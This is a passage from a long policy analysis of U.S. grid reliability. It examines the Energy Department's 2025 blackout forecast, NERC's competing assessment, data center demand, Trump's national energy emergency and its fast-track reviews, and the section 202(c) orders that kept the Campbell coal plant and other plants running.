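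PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states between the mid-Atlantic coast and Illinois, had the worst result. In the model, its peak demand grows from about 162 GW to 187 GW by 2030, and new data centers account for some 15 GW of the increase. Owners close 16.7 GW of plants, most of them coal. Developers add 38.9 GW, but 25 GW of this is solar and only 4.5 GW is gas. PJM's loss-of-load hours rise from 2.4 a year to 430.

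If every plant due to close stays open instead, the hours fall by half, to 214. If 10.5 GW of "perfect capacity" (an imaginary plant that never breaks down or runs out of fuel) is also added, they fall to 1.4, which is fewer than today.

That last step adds only about 4% to PJM's capacity, yet it nearly eliminates the shortage. Demand peaks for only a few hours a year but is slightly lower for many more, so once supply falls below that slightly lower level, each missing gigawatt adds many hours of shortage. A forecaster who leaves out a modest amount of new supply can therefore predict an alarming number of them. In 2025 PJM held a special fast-track round for new plants that attracted proposals for 11 GW. That is about the amount needed to close the gap in this example, though developers may not build all the plants, and real plants sometimes fail.

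The department contradicts itself about whether its added-capacity case includes plant closures. In its summary, the department says that it does, but it labels its table of added capacity as having no closures. The regional results fit the table. California runs short in the model only when plants close, and it has no shortage in the added-capacity case, even though the department added no capacity in the West. If the table is right, the country would need to keep old plants open and add 23 GW of perfect capacity to bring its loss-of-load hours down to 13.3. Among its smaller errors, the department describes the 8 GW of new data centers it assigns to Texas as 62% of the national total, when they are about 16%.

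### What the hundredfold figure measures

Officials presented the result as a forecast of blackouts. The U.S. Department of Energy's press release *Department of Energy Releases Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025) opens with a warning that "blackouts could increase by 100 times in 2030". A reader could easily conclude that the average household would be without power for 818 hours a year, or more than a month.

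The department seems to have counted an hour once in the national figure of 817.7 hours if any region was short of power, because the regional figures add up to only slightly more, about 926 hours. The model therefore does not show the whole country short of power for 817.7 hours. Most of the regional hours are in PJM and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the Great Plains. Unserved energy, the demand that could not be met, gives a better sense of what customers would lose. In the case with closures, it reached 0.0465% of national demand, equal to about four hours of average use per year. This is roughly ninety times the current level and well outside the department's standard, but it is a much smaller loss than 818 hours suggests.

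The analysts also explained that unserved energy "represents the unrealizable AI and data center load growth", and did not mean that grid operators would let demand growth endanger the system. The model adds up demand that the grid could not serve. In practice, operators would refuse or delay the data centers before they allowed outages.

This changes the kind of emergency the forecast supports. If data centers have to wait, AI companies lose time, which may alarm someone who believes the race with China is close, but households and hospitals keep their power. They would face some risk if operators connected too many data centers while counting on power plants that never get built, but that risk can be managed by deciding how fast to connect new customers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing* (2025) emphasizes the analysts' explanation.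 The office, which represents household electricity customers, accused the department of turning "a data center problem into a resource adequacy problem".

### The critics and the department's defense

Much of the criticism concerns the department's use of a looser standard of proof for plant closures than for new plants. According to GridLab, a nonprofit that provides technical advice on the grid, federal data from June 2025 showed 52 GW of plants due to close by 2030, half the department's figure. The other half came from closures that owners had announced but not yet acted on. Owners can easily change their minds at that stage, especially when demand and prices are rising. Yet the department counted these closures and left out new plants that were at a similarly early stage.

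GridLab's own account of new supply is less convincing. It accused the department of undercounting additions, but the federal data it preferred showed 200 GW in total, slightly less than the department's 209 GW. The federal data differed in the mix, which included 35 GW of gas and 53 GW of batteries. GridLab counted both as "firm", meaning available on demand. Batteries help through a short evening peak, but they may run down during a long winter storm, and the department found that most of the remaining shortages came in winter. The department used "firm" only for gas and similar plants, but its simulation still counted what solar, wind and batteries could supply in each hour.

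Nine state attorneys general asked the department to reconsider, objecting that its analysis presumes markets, grid operators and state regulators "will take no action in the next five years", according to the clean energy news outlet Canary Media. Their objection was fair for the period after 2026. PJM, SPP and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, had all proposed fast-track programs for new plants, which GridLab expected to add 43 GW by 2030. The department had counted 13.5 GW of new firm supply in those three regions, though federal regulators did not approve the MISO and SPP programs until after it had published its analysis.

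Not all the critics favored clean energy. Kent Chandler, a former head of Kentucky's utility commission who now works at the free-market R Street Institute, told Utility Dive that the assumptions were "near-extreme" and the result was an interesting scenario but not the last word. The data center figure, at least, was not near-extreme, since it sat in the middle of the published forecasts, and GridLab called the total demand growth aggressive but "not necessarily unreasonable". A better objection to the total is that it may count some data center demand twice. The analysts added their 50 GW to the NERC forecasts and conceded that they could not tell how much data center demand those forecasts already included.

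Critics also objected to the procedure. *DOE’s Resource Adequacy Report*, a summary by the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United, argues that the study was in effect a regulation, so the department should have opened it to public comment and peer review. The objection matters more because the department has used the study. Kranz reports that the department cited it in August 2025 when it renewed its order keeping the Campbell coal plant in Michigan open.

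Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the findings confirmed that the country could not continue on a "dangerous path of energy subtraction", according to OK Energy Today's *Energy Department’s grid study results in warning about growing prospects of brownouts* (2025). The department's best defense came from NERC, whose data and model it had adapted. NERC's *Statement on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) noted "important differences in data and assumptions" but agreed that there was an urgent need to maintain enough generation for rapidly growing demand.

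### NERC's own forecast

Six months later, NERC published its own long-term forecast, in which it agreed with the department about the direction of the problem but not its size. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) covers 23 areas of the United States and Canada and finds that 13 of them face difficulties over the next ten years. The table compares NERC's loss-of-load hours with the department's for the four grids that featured most in the debate.

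| Grid | U.S. Department of Energy, 2030, with closures | U.S. Department of Energy, 2030, no closures | NERC, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and Midwest) | 430.3 | 213.7 | 9.97 |
| SPP (Great Plains) | 379.6 | 47.8 | 0 |
| ERCOT (most of Texas) | 45.0 | 20.3 | 3.64 |
| MISO (Midwest and part of the South) | 37.8 | 0 | 6.61 |

The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable. NERC studied an earlier year and used a method that weighs many possible combinations of weather and breakdowns. It also left out 65 GW of power plant closures over the decade that owners had announced but not begun to process. It assumed that the Texas grid operator would use a new authority to cut off large customers in an emergency. Yet NERC reached its lower figures using newer and much higher demand forecasts, so the gap is not explained by NERC expecting demand to grow less.

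Ten hours a year in PJM is still four times the threshold for high risk, which MISO and Texas also exceed. NERC's model gave even larger numbers for parts of the West, including 310 hours in the Great Basin, but NERC cautioned that the western figures are higher because they are not probability-weighted averages. The model also left out most of the plants in the new fast-track programs. In MISO, building those plants on time would eliminate the shortfall in reserves.

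A cautious official could reasonably cite NERC's numbers as grounds for building faster and for thinking carefully before a large plant closes. But the numbers are not evidence that outages are about to become a hundred times more common, and the problem they show is in particular regions, so it is poorly described as a single national emergency.

### What had happened by 2026

NERC expected every area to have enough supply for normal conditions in the summer of 2026. Developers had added more than 58 GW of new resources in a year, while forecast peak demand had risen by about 11 GW. In Texas, where the fear of data center growth was greatest, expected supply was up 12% and forecast peak demand was down 4.5%. NERC still saw a higher risk of shortages in extreme weather in New England, the Northwest and Saskatchewan, and a local risk in far west Texas, where power lines were the constraint.

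Closures had also slowed. Foley & Lardner's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card But Read the Fine Print* puts them at about 8 GW, far below the additions. It also reports that federal forecasters lowered their forecast for Texas as large customers connected more slowly than planned. In October 2025, they had expected demand there in the first nine months of 2026 to be 14% higher than in the same period of 2025.

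One adequate summer does not refute a forecast for 2030, because the department's model showed few shortages on the current system and the department expected developers to finish most of their 209 GW by 2026. Early evidence does go against its assumption that little would follow. Between July and December 2025, the capacity of planned plants with signed connection agreements in MISO grew from 54 to more than 70 GW. Most of it was solar and batteries, which NERC credits with much of the improvement in 2026. Trump's emergency declaration leaves solar and storage out of its definition of energy, as Kranz points out, so it did little for the fastest-growing part of the supply.

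Data centers have caused a different reliability problem. NERC described an incident in which data centers and similar customers on the eastern grid suddenly switched to backup generators, cutting demand by about 1.5 GW. A sudden drop like this raises voltage and frequency and can damage equipment. More power plants would not prevent such drops. NERC responded with an alert on how operators should study and connect these customers.

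### Why requests for power overstate demand

Before building a data center, a developer asks a utility for a connection and states how much power the site will need. These requests add up to a very large amount of power, much of which will never become demand. A developer can approach several utilities about one project and build wherever power comes soonest. Some developers ask before they have land, money or a tenant, because a place in the line is valuable in itself. Others request enough power for a full campus that they will fill over many years, if at all.

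Forecasters try to correct for this. NERC counts a project only once its developer has made the kind of commitment utilities need to plan the grid around it. Even so, in January 2026 it reported that revised forecasts in Texas and PJM showed some large projects slowing down or not appearing in the near term, while requests for later years kept growing. Texas planners also lowered their forecast after observing how much power large customers drew at peak times. Some computing sites had cut their use when supply was tight.

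Demand forecasts can also be too low. NERC has raised its estimate of ten-year growth in summer peak demand every year since 2022, from 55 GW to 80, then 132, then 224. If the latest estimate is even half right, a planner who dismissed the 2022 figure as inflated will have badly underestimated demand. If planners build too little, data centers wait or the grid runs short of power, but if they build too much, somebody has to pay for plants and lines that nobody uses. Without special rules, that could include ordinary customers.

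### Power as a limit on American AI

The department claimed that without intervention it would be impossible for the grid to serve AI's growth while staying reliable and affordable. It also claimed that failing to power the data centers "needed to win the AI arms race" could let adversaries control digital infrastructure. AI companies did have large plans. OpenAI and Oracle's 4.5 GW agreement alone would account for 9% of the growth the department expected from data centers by 2030.

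The expected need was smaller than the doubling of the country's energy that Trump had called for at Davos. Six months later, his Energy Department forecast that peak demand would rise 15% by 2030 from all causes. The 50 GW for new data centers was under 6% of the 2030 peak.

The AI Action Plan compares the American grid with China's, which is growing faster. That growth is an advantage, because a country that is always building power plants has the factories and workers to build more. But most of a national grid serves homes, factories and transport, so the United States can build far less than China in total and still have enough electricity for AI, provided it can supply tens of gigawatts where companies want to build data centers. China also needs advanced chips to use its electricity for AI, and these were harder for it to get.

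If the shortfall is a few percent of supply, companies may be able to overcome it by paying more. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips loses money every day they sit idle, so it can afford to pay well above the normal price for power. It can also agree to use less when the grid is under strain. A Duke University study cited by GridLab found that the existing grid could take on 100 GW of large new customers with little effect if they were flexible in this way. The main test is in Texas, where NERC expects cuts by large customers and similar programs to provide 13.3 GW in the summer of 2026 and 53.1 GW by 2030.

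Flexibility has drawbacks. A data center that shuts down for a few hours loses that computing, and one that switches to diesel generators pollutes the air nearby. Some services cannot pause at all. But a company can weigh these drawbacks against waiting for a new plant, whereas the department described an impossibility. Robb (2026) made a similar distinction in testimony to Congress for NERC: "The challenge is not whether we have the resources and technical ability." He saw the difficulty as matching the pace of change to what a reliable grid needs.

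Money helps less with delays that no single company controls. At least 390 of the nearly 900 transmission projects that NERC tracked were behind their original schedule, and NERC named siting and permitting among the most common causes. Local opposition, scarce equipment and financing problems were also delaying new plants in PJM. NERC asked governments to streamline permits for power lines and plants, and asked state regulators and grid operators to make sure they could delay a plant's closure where reliability required it. Those recommendations overlap with what the Trump administration wanted, but NERC would have each region's grid planners decide which plants are needed, after studying what would happen without them.

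## The national energy emergency and the powers it opens

Trump declared the energy emergency on 20 January 2025, more than five months before his Energy Department published its forecast of a shortage. The declaration gave officials a reason to use fast procedures that already existed in other laws and rules, but it created no new powers. The Interior Department cited it when approving a uranium mine, an oil terminal and a coal mine after reviews lasting days or weeks. It did much less for data centers, because it covers energy supply and data centers are energy users.

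### How the National Emergencies Act works

A declaration under the National Emergencies Act gives officials access only to powers in other statutes, each with its own conditions. A court can therefore accept that an emergency exists and still rule that an agency exceeded its authority.

Congress passed the Act in 1976 to restrain presidents, and the original version let Congress end an emergency by its own vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that the president must have the chance to veto such votes. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Justice Neil Gorsuch later described the result as "a one-way ratchet" that moves power from Congress to the president, as Kranz recounts.

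The one-year limit is also weak, because a president can renew an emergency by publishing a short notice. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades.

Kranz objects that the energy emergency has no natural end. She contrasts it with the emergencies presidents declared after the September 2001 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and the 2009 flu pandemic. Long emergencies are not unusual, as the Iran example shows, but most of them impose sanctions or trade limits on foreigners. Trump was using this one to change how the government reviews projects at home.

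### What Trump declared

In Order 14156, Trump mostly described a threat that he said already existed in January 2025. He called the energy supply "precariously inadequate and intermittent". The order's main forecast is about powering "the next generation of technology".

That phrase includes AI, but it also fits chip factories and anything else new that uses a lot of power. Trump dropped it when he renewed the emergency in January 2026. In his Federal Register notice, he warns only that the country risks "stalling technological innovation" if it fails to develop reliable energy. The renewal therefore refers to AI even less directly than the original did, although his officials were by then regularly citing AI's demand for power.

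The Federal Register's editors keep a list of later documents connected to the declaration. As of July 2026, it included the April 2025 order on the grid, a coal order and five decisions about defense funding, but not Order 14318, the main order on data centers.

The Act requires a president to name the powers he will use, but Trump formally invoked only one, a military construction power that he made available to the Army to fix weaknesses in the energy supply the armed forces depend on. Otherwise, he left agencies to find emergency powers they already had. Where those powers need no presidential declaration, as with section 202(c), the declaration mainly served to tell officials that he wanted them to act.

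Agencies had to send him a recommendation if they thought they needed to take private land or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry toward national defense. He told them to use emergency rules when checking whether energy projects would harm endangered species. He also told a committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act to meet at least every three months. Officials had to decide within 20 days whether an application for exemption was eligible, and the committee had to be able to resolve it within another 140 days.

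### Why the order leaves out wind, solar and batteries

Order 14156 defines energy as oil, natural gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals. It omits wind, sunlight and electricity storage. Kranz argues that a government facing a real shortage would want power from every source, so the omission suggests that Trump was using the emergency to promote the fuels he preferred.

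The administration answers that the grid needs power that is available on demand. Trump made this argument most directly in a February 2026 order on coal, the Federal Register's *Strengthening United States National Defense With America's Beautiful Clean Coal Power Generation* (2026), writing that the grid serving military bases and defense factories must be "not reliant on intermittent energy sources". The NERC and Energy Department forecasts support part of this argument, since both allowed for the hours when solar power is unavailable. An official who could speed up only a few projects might reasonably start with those that can run on a cold night.

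But intermittency doesn't explain the omission of batteries, which operators can switch on when needed, if only for a few hours. The administration also went beyond favoring gas and coal by pausing federal approvals for wind projects. In December 2025 it halted work on five large wind farms off the East Coast, some of them already delivering power. The Interior Department cited national security, which the developers challenged in court as a pretext. In Order 14156, Trump had named the Northeast as one of the two regions where the energy problem was worst. The Energy Department had also counted 32 GW of new wind in its forecast for 2030, so stopping wind farms could only add to the shortage it predicted.

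Courts have since ruled against several of these measures. A federal court struck down the pause on wind approvals in December 2025, and the Interior Department dropped its appeal the following June (Farah and Clark, *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight*, 2026). Also that June, another judge found that renewable energy developers were likely to win a case against federal solar and wind policies (Farah, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*, 2026). In August, a Trump-nominated judge ordered the Pentagon to end its own halt on wind projects. Patteson described that halt as part of a government-wide attempt to block wind power (*Trump-nominated judge orders Pentagon to end halt on wind projects*, 2026).

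The shortage may still be real. Forecasters outside the administration also expected tight supply in several regions, and a government can respond badly to a real problem. The omission is better evidence about motive, because it shows that officials were willing to give up some new electricity supply to pursue other goals.

### Interior's 14-day and 28-day reviews

On 23 April 2025, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for energy projects that need its approval, such as mines on federal land. They speed up reviews under NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act. A company can ask for the faster reviews if its project fits the definition of energy in Order 14156, which excludes solar and wind farms.

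| Type of NEPA review | Normal time | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | Up to one year | About 14 days |
| Environmental impact statement | Two years | About 28 days |

Both emergency limits are about 4% of the normal time. Kranz describes three projects that went through the procedures in 2025.

The first was Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah that had been inactive since 1988. The Bureau of Land Management, part of the department, approved its reopening and expansion on 23 May, 11 days after announcing the review. The bureau did not ask for public comment on its analysis and gave Native American tribes in the area one week to respond. The tribes raised concerns about water contamination, damage to cultural sites and the use of emergency procedures. The bureau recorded these concerns in its final assessment but did not explain how, or whether,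 it dealt with them.

In July the bureau approved the expansion of a Utah terminal that transfers crude oil from trucks to rail cars, from 20,000 barrels a day to 100,000. The oil could go to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The bureau published its assessment on the day of the decision and described consultation with tribes in it as "ongoing", although by then the tribes had little chance of influencing the result.

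The third project was an expansion of the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming, which gives the company access to more than 9 million tons of federal coal. Another Interior agency completed the full impact statement in 28 days. It took comments on what to study but published no draft analysis for comment.

None of the three is a data center or a power plant. The coal and uranium could eventually help generate electricity for data centers and many other customers, but very little American electricity comes from oil. The procedures don't appear to stop a company from requesting a fast review of a gas plant on federal land that would supply a data center. The data center itself would not qualify, because it doesn't produce, transport or refine energy.

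The procedures are based on an Interior Department rule that lets officials act before completing an environmental document if they need to control the immediate effects of an emergency and prevent harm to life, property or important resources. For further action in response to the emergency, they can use "alternative arrangements" in place of the usual review. If the effects could be significant, they need authorization from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA.

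Agencies have used rules of this kind to respond to particular events, such as fires, floods, oil spills, and a wildfire that destroyed wild horses' habitat, after which the horses were rounded up. But the 2025 procedures are open to a whole class of projects, and a company's request starts the process. Kranz thinks this fits the rule awkwardly. The Black Butte mine would take months or years to add to the energy supply, and the company expects to dig coal there until 2039.

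The best reply is that officials must act well before a shortage because energy projects take so long to build. That is a sensible argument for planning ahead, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule about immediate effects, and it doesn't explain why each project needed a 14-day or 28-day review. If a mine will operate for 14 years, a few more months of study would delay only a small part of its output. Officials approved Velvet-Wood in 11 days, but construction was only beginning in November 2025, more than five months later.

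A fast review can also still be challenged on ordinary grounds. Officials must describe a project's likely environmental effects and consider reasonable alternatives, however quickly they work. A company that begins work based on an 11-day review therefore risks losing its approval in court.

### Emergency permits from the Army Corps

Trump gave similar instructions about permits from the Army Corps of Engineers. In the Federal Register text of Order 14156, he gave agencies 30 days to list energy projects that might qualify for the Corps' emergency procedures. He told them to use those procedures "to the fullest extent possible and consistent with applicable law" and to report on progress at least every 30 days while the emergency lasted.

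Kranz's account of the emergency's first year gives no example of a permit that the Corps issued under these instructions. A pipeline or gas plant serving a data center could meet the order's definition of energy supply, but a developer who wants to fill a wetland for the data center's own buildings would need another basis for a faster permit.

### Defense money for coal and the grid

Trump used the emergency a second way on 20 April 2026, when he signed five decisions under the Defense Production Act. They let the Energy Department support coal, oil, natural gas, grid equipment and large energy projects with loans, loan guarantees and promises to buy. Normally the president must make a written finding for each action, notify Congress and wait before money is released. Trump waived those conditions for all five sectors.

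Trump based each waiver on both the energy emergency and a finding that a shortfall would "severely impair national defense capability". In *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026), the law firm Akin Gump describes that finding as enough for a waiver. If so, Trump may not have needed the energy emergency here either.

AI plays a small and uneven part in these decisions. In the coal decision, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), Trump wrote that without enough coal power the country would lack stable electricity for military bases, industry and "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". The grid equipment decision, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), does not mention AI, but it covers transformers, substations and high-voltage lines, which data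 centers need whatever fuel supplies their power.

Reporters gave other reasons for the timing. In *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* (2026), Bloomberg Government reported that the administration was under pressure to lower oil, gasoline and electricity costs. Transport Topics' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act for Energy Projects* mentioned AI's growing demand for energy alongside the war with Iran and the coming midterm elections.

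The five decisions let the department spend funds that Congress had already approved, including some from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, but provided no new money. According to Akin Gump, the Act's main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. Boudreau reported in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (2026) that three weeks after that date the department was turning to Defense Production Act money to get more out of the existing grid, because a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

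### The states' lawsuit

Washington and fourteen other states sued the administration in federal court in Seattle on 9 May 2025. They argued that Trump had told agencies to use emergency powers in circumstances that the agencies' own statutes do not cover, and they challenged two groups of agency decisions that followed. They did not ask the judge to decide whether the country faced an energy emergency.

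A direct court challenge to the energy emergency declaration would probably have failed. In 2020 a federal judge refused to decide whether the situation at the southern border was an emergency, because the National Emergencies Act gave "no guidance" on that question. Inventing a test would have required the judge to make policy.

Courts have been much more willing to examine how officials use emergency powers. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down Biden's cancellation of student debt, which he had based on the Covid-19 emergency. The justices ruled that a law allowing officials to "waive or modify" loan rules did not allow them to cancel debts on that scale. They did not doubt the emergency itself. The states' approach to the energy emergency is similar, since a court could rule for them without deciding whether Trump was right about the energy supply.

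The states' suit was still at the first stage in October 2026, when the judge heard the administration's request to dismiss it. According to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*, the judge saw a wider problem in how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions".

If the states can challenge the policy as a whole, a judge may have to rule together on projects as different as an oil terminal and a power line, which might not deserve the same answer. If they must challenge each decision separately, they will need to find every project in time and pay for a case against each one, while agencies complete reviews in two to four weeks. Builders could finish some projects before a court ruled.

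Challenging approvals separately would help opponents in one way, because a judge reviewing a single approval can ask whether officials gave a genuine and reasonable explanation. The Supreme Court did this in 2019 when it blocked a new census question because the government's stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Opponents of a fast-tracked mine could cite the government's treatment of wind power to argue that the shortage was not the real reason for fast-tracking it.

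### The August 2026 emergency over grid equipment

On 26 August 2026, Trump declared an emergency that is legally separate from the one over energy supply and much more specific. In the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), he found that foreign-made equipment for power plants and high-voltage lines poses a threat, because a foreign government might use hidden access in it to interfere with the grid, or a trade dispute might cut off supplies.

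Trump based the order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The declaration allows the Energy Secretary to prohibit buying or installing equipment if a listed foreign entity controls the supplier and the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. The order covers transformers, large generators, gas turbines, grid batteries and the inverters that connect solar farms to the grid. The secretary can also require utilities to isolate or remove equipment they already have, after considering the effect on reliability and whether safe replacements are available.

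The case for this emergency doesn't depend on AI. Trump mentioned AI once, in a sentence that also lists data centers, advanced manufacturing and defense production. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) traces the order to one that Trump issued in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

The effect on data center construction will depend on how strictly the Energy Department applies the order. Trump gave the department 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish the rules. It can approve suppliers in advance or allow purchases with security conditions, which would limit delays. If it bans many suppliers before American factories can replace them, utilities will wait longer for transformers and turbines that are already scarce.

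## Emergency orders that keep old power plants running

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that stopped the owners of at least seven old power plants from closing them. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the first order, for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, was unlawful. Two months later Wright issued another order for the same plant. Its owner had by then spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

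### The wording of section 202(c)

Section 202(c) applies during a war or when the energy secretary determines that "an emergency exists". The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of power plants, lines, fuel or water, or "other causes". The secretary may then order temporary connections between power systems, and whatever generation will in his judgment "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". Congress did not specify how near or severe a shortage has to be, and that was the central issue in the lawsuit over the Campbell plant.

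An order can require a plant to run even when running conflicts with an environmental law, such as an emissions limit. An order that creates such a conflict can last no more than 90 days. The law firm Jones Day explains in *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) that the department can renew such an order for up to 90 days at a time. Congress did not limit the number of renewals.

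Earlier secretaries mostly used the power in wartime or during extreme weather. Modern orders typically responded to a hurricane or cold spell already under way, and often let a plant temporarily exceed its air pollution limits, according to Utility Dive. POWER magazine's *DOE Issues Rare Emergency Order to Delay Michigan Coal Plant Retirement* (2025) contrasts those orders with Wright's, which he issued before any shortage had occurred. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand* quotes Michigan's attorney general claiming that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement unless the utility or a local government body had asked it to.

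### The Campbell plant

The Campbell plant, in West Olive near Lake Michigan, can produce 1,420 megawatts (MW), a little over 1% of the 2025 peak demand on the grid run by MISO, the Midwest grid operator. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on 31 May 2025, fifteen years before the end of its design life. The company committed to the closure in a 2022 settlement, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump Administration Illegally Extends Michigan Coal Plant a Third Time* (2025).

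Consumers also had to show what would replace the plant. It bought a 1,200 MW gas plant in Covert, Michigan, and planned a mix of other new and expanded sources. Michigan's utility commission and MISO approved the plan. They found the new sources would meet reliability standards, cost less, pollute less and more than make up for the lost output, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

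Wright issued his first order on 23 May 2025, eight days before the closure date. He relied heavily on an assessment that NERC, the grid reliability body, had published nine days earlier. NERC had found MISO at "elevated risk" of running short of reserves that summer if demand was high or plants produced little. Wright added that Michigan had lost about 2,700 MW of coal capacity since 2020 and a nuclear plant in 2022, and that MISO as a whole had lost 1,575 MW of gas and coal plants since the previous summer.

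Those were real reasons for concern, but "elevated" is the middle of the three levels in NERC's seasonal assessments and describes a region that may run short of reserves in worse-than-normal conditions. Regulators had approved Campbell's closure knowing the plant would be gone that summer, because the company had planned its replacement around that date.

Wright then renewed the order every three months. The seventh order, No. 202-26-51 according to the Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency* (2026), runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027. Congress limited such orders to 90 days at a time, but when this one expires, Campbell will have stayed open for more than twenty months after its planned closure.

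### How AI entered the stated reasons

The first order was about the summer of 2025. Wright first mentioned AI in the second, in August 2025. Kranz notes that Wright quoted a forecast of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI" from his department's July grid report as evidence that the emergency would continue into later years.

By the sixth order, in August 2026, much of the argument was about data centers. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), Wright cited NERC's finding that MISO faced a high risk of shortfalls over five years because data centers were adding demand while older plants closed. He quoted MISO's warning about the growth of very large customers. He also quoted Trump's April 2025 order on the grid and April 2026 decision on coal funding, both of which mention AI. A January 2026 order for PJM, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*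 (2026), cites the AI Action Plan.

Most of this evidence concerns later years. Wright's own order includes NERC's expectation that data center demand in MISO would accelerate in 2027 and beyond, after the order's 90 days ended. It also quotes MISO's report of "gains in offered capacity outpacing pressure of load growth" in the April 2026 capacity auction, in which power plants commit to be available. An earlier survey by MISO and its member states, cited by POWER magazine, had projected a shortfall of 1.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2027, almost exactly Campbell's capacity, growing to 8.2 GW by 2030.

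Wright argued that the later shortage matters now because a closed coal plant is hard to reopen. Once it closes, the staff leave, contracts and permits lapse, and the owner may begin taking it apart. New plants from MISO's fast-track program are at least three years away, and buyers of gas turbines may wait up to seven years. By this reasoning, if the region will need Campbell in 2028, the plant has to keep running until then.

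This is the best argument for the orders, but it concerns long-term planning, which state regulators normally handle by comparing an old plant with other ways to meet demand. Michigan's regulators had made that comparison and chosen the other sources. They could have revisited that decision if new data centers had changed the forecast, but Wright did not ask whether they would.

The expected data centers had also run into permitting setbacks. On an October 2026 earnings call, Garrick Rochow, chief executive of Consumers' parent company CMS Energy, blamed the setbacks on political "spin" and predicted progress after the midterm elections, Martucci (2026) reported in *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms*.

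### Whether the grid needed the plant

The department answers its critics by citing the plant's record. In June 2025, when a heat wave hit the Midwest, Campbell ran at 61% of capacity. MISO issued grid alerts on more than 40 of the 69 days between 11 June and 18 August, according to the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), the plant also produced over 650 MW every day before and during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, which the department took as proof that closing it would have weakened the grid.

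The storm is the department's strongest example. On 24 January, MISO declared the second of three levels of energy emergency for its northern and central regions, because plants had broken down while demand was high. At the third level, operators cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. MISO had little spare power that day, and it was using a plant that would otherwise have been closed.

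Campbell did less over longer periods, producing about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January through May 2026, or roughly 28% of what it could have produced at full power. Michael Lenoff, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice who represents challengers of the orders, pointed to federal data showing that the plant had stopped generating for several stretches in the summer and fall of 2025. Canary Media's *Trump cites ‘emergency’ to keep Michigan coal plant online into winter* quotes him as doubting that the plant could be relied on in an emergency.

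Output figures and a count of alerts cannot show that customers would have lost power without Campbell. An operator with a coal plant available will often run it on a hot day instead of something more expensive. An alert is a notice to plant owners to be ready, which doesn't mean that supply has run out. To show that Campbell was necessary, the department would need to subtract its output from supply in the worst hours and check whether the remaining plants, including the gas plant at Covert, could have covered demand. Earthjustice's claim that nobody needed the plant's electricity at any point in the first year would need the same calculation, and the January emergency makes that claim harder to accept.

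### What the orders cost and who pays

The first order cost Consumers $53 million after subtracting what the plant earned by selling electricity, or about $590,000 a day over 90 days. By 31 March 2026, losses had reached $180 million, according to Rives (2026) of S&P Global. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) uses the company's financial filings to calculate that losses passed $248 million in June, or $642,000 a day. By October, the company put its spending at more than $300 million.

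The Energy Department can order a plant to run but cannot decide who pays. In some regions, the electricity market's existing rules let the owner recover the cost. Otherwise, the owner has to ask a state regulator or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that oversees wholesale electricity sales. In June 2025, Consumers Energy asked FERC to add a rule to MISO's market that would share out Campbell's costs. FERC agreed in August, in its *Order on Complaint* (2025).

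Consumer and environmental groups argued that customers should not pay for a plant that nobody had shown to benefit them, but FERC rejected this argument for both Campbell and Eddystone, a plant in Pennsylvania. Electricity customers therefore pay, including households in the Midwest with no connection to AI. The Campbell orders cite future demand from data centers as one reason to keep the plant running, but the data centers' developers do not have to cover its losses.

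### The other plants

In May 2025 Wright also stopped the closure of two oil and gas units at Eddystone. In December he did the same for four coal plants that were due to stop running that month. Together with Campbell, these plants have a capacity of about 4.3 GW.

| Plant | Location and fuel | Capacity covered | First order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddystone | Pennsylvania, oil and gas | 760 MW | 30 May 2025 | Three renewals, the third to 24 May 2026 |
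| Centralia | Washington, coal | 730 MW | 16 December 2025 | Renewed in 2026 |
| Schahfer | Indiana, coal | 847 MW | 23 December 2025 | Renewed in 2026 |
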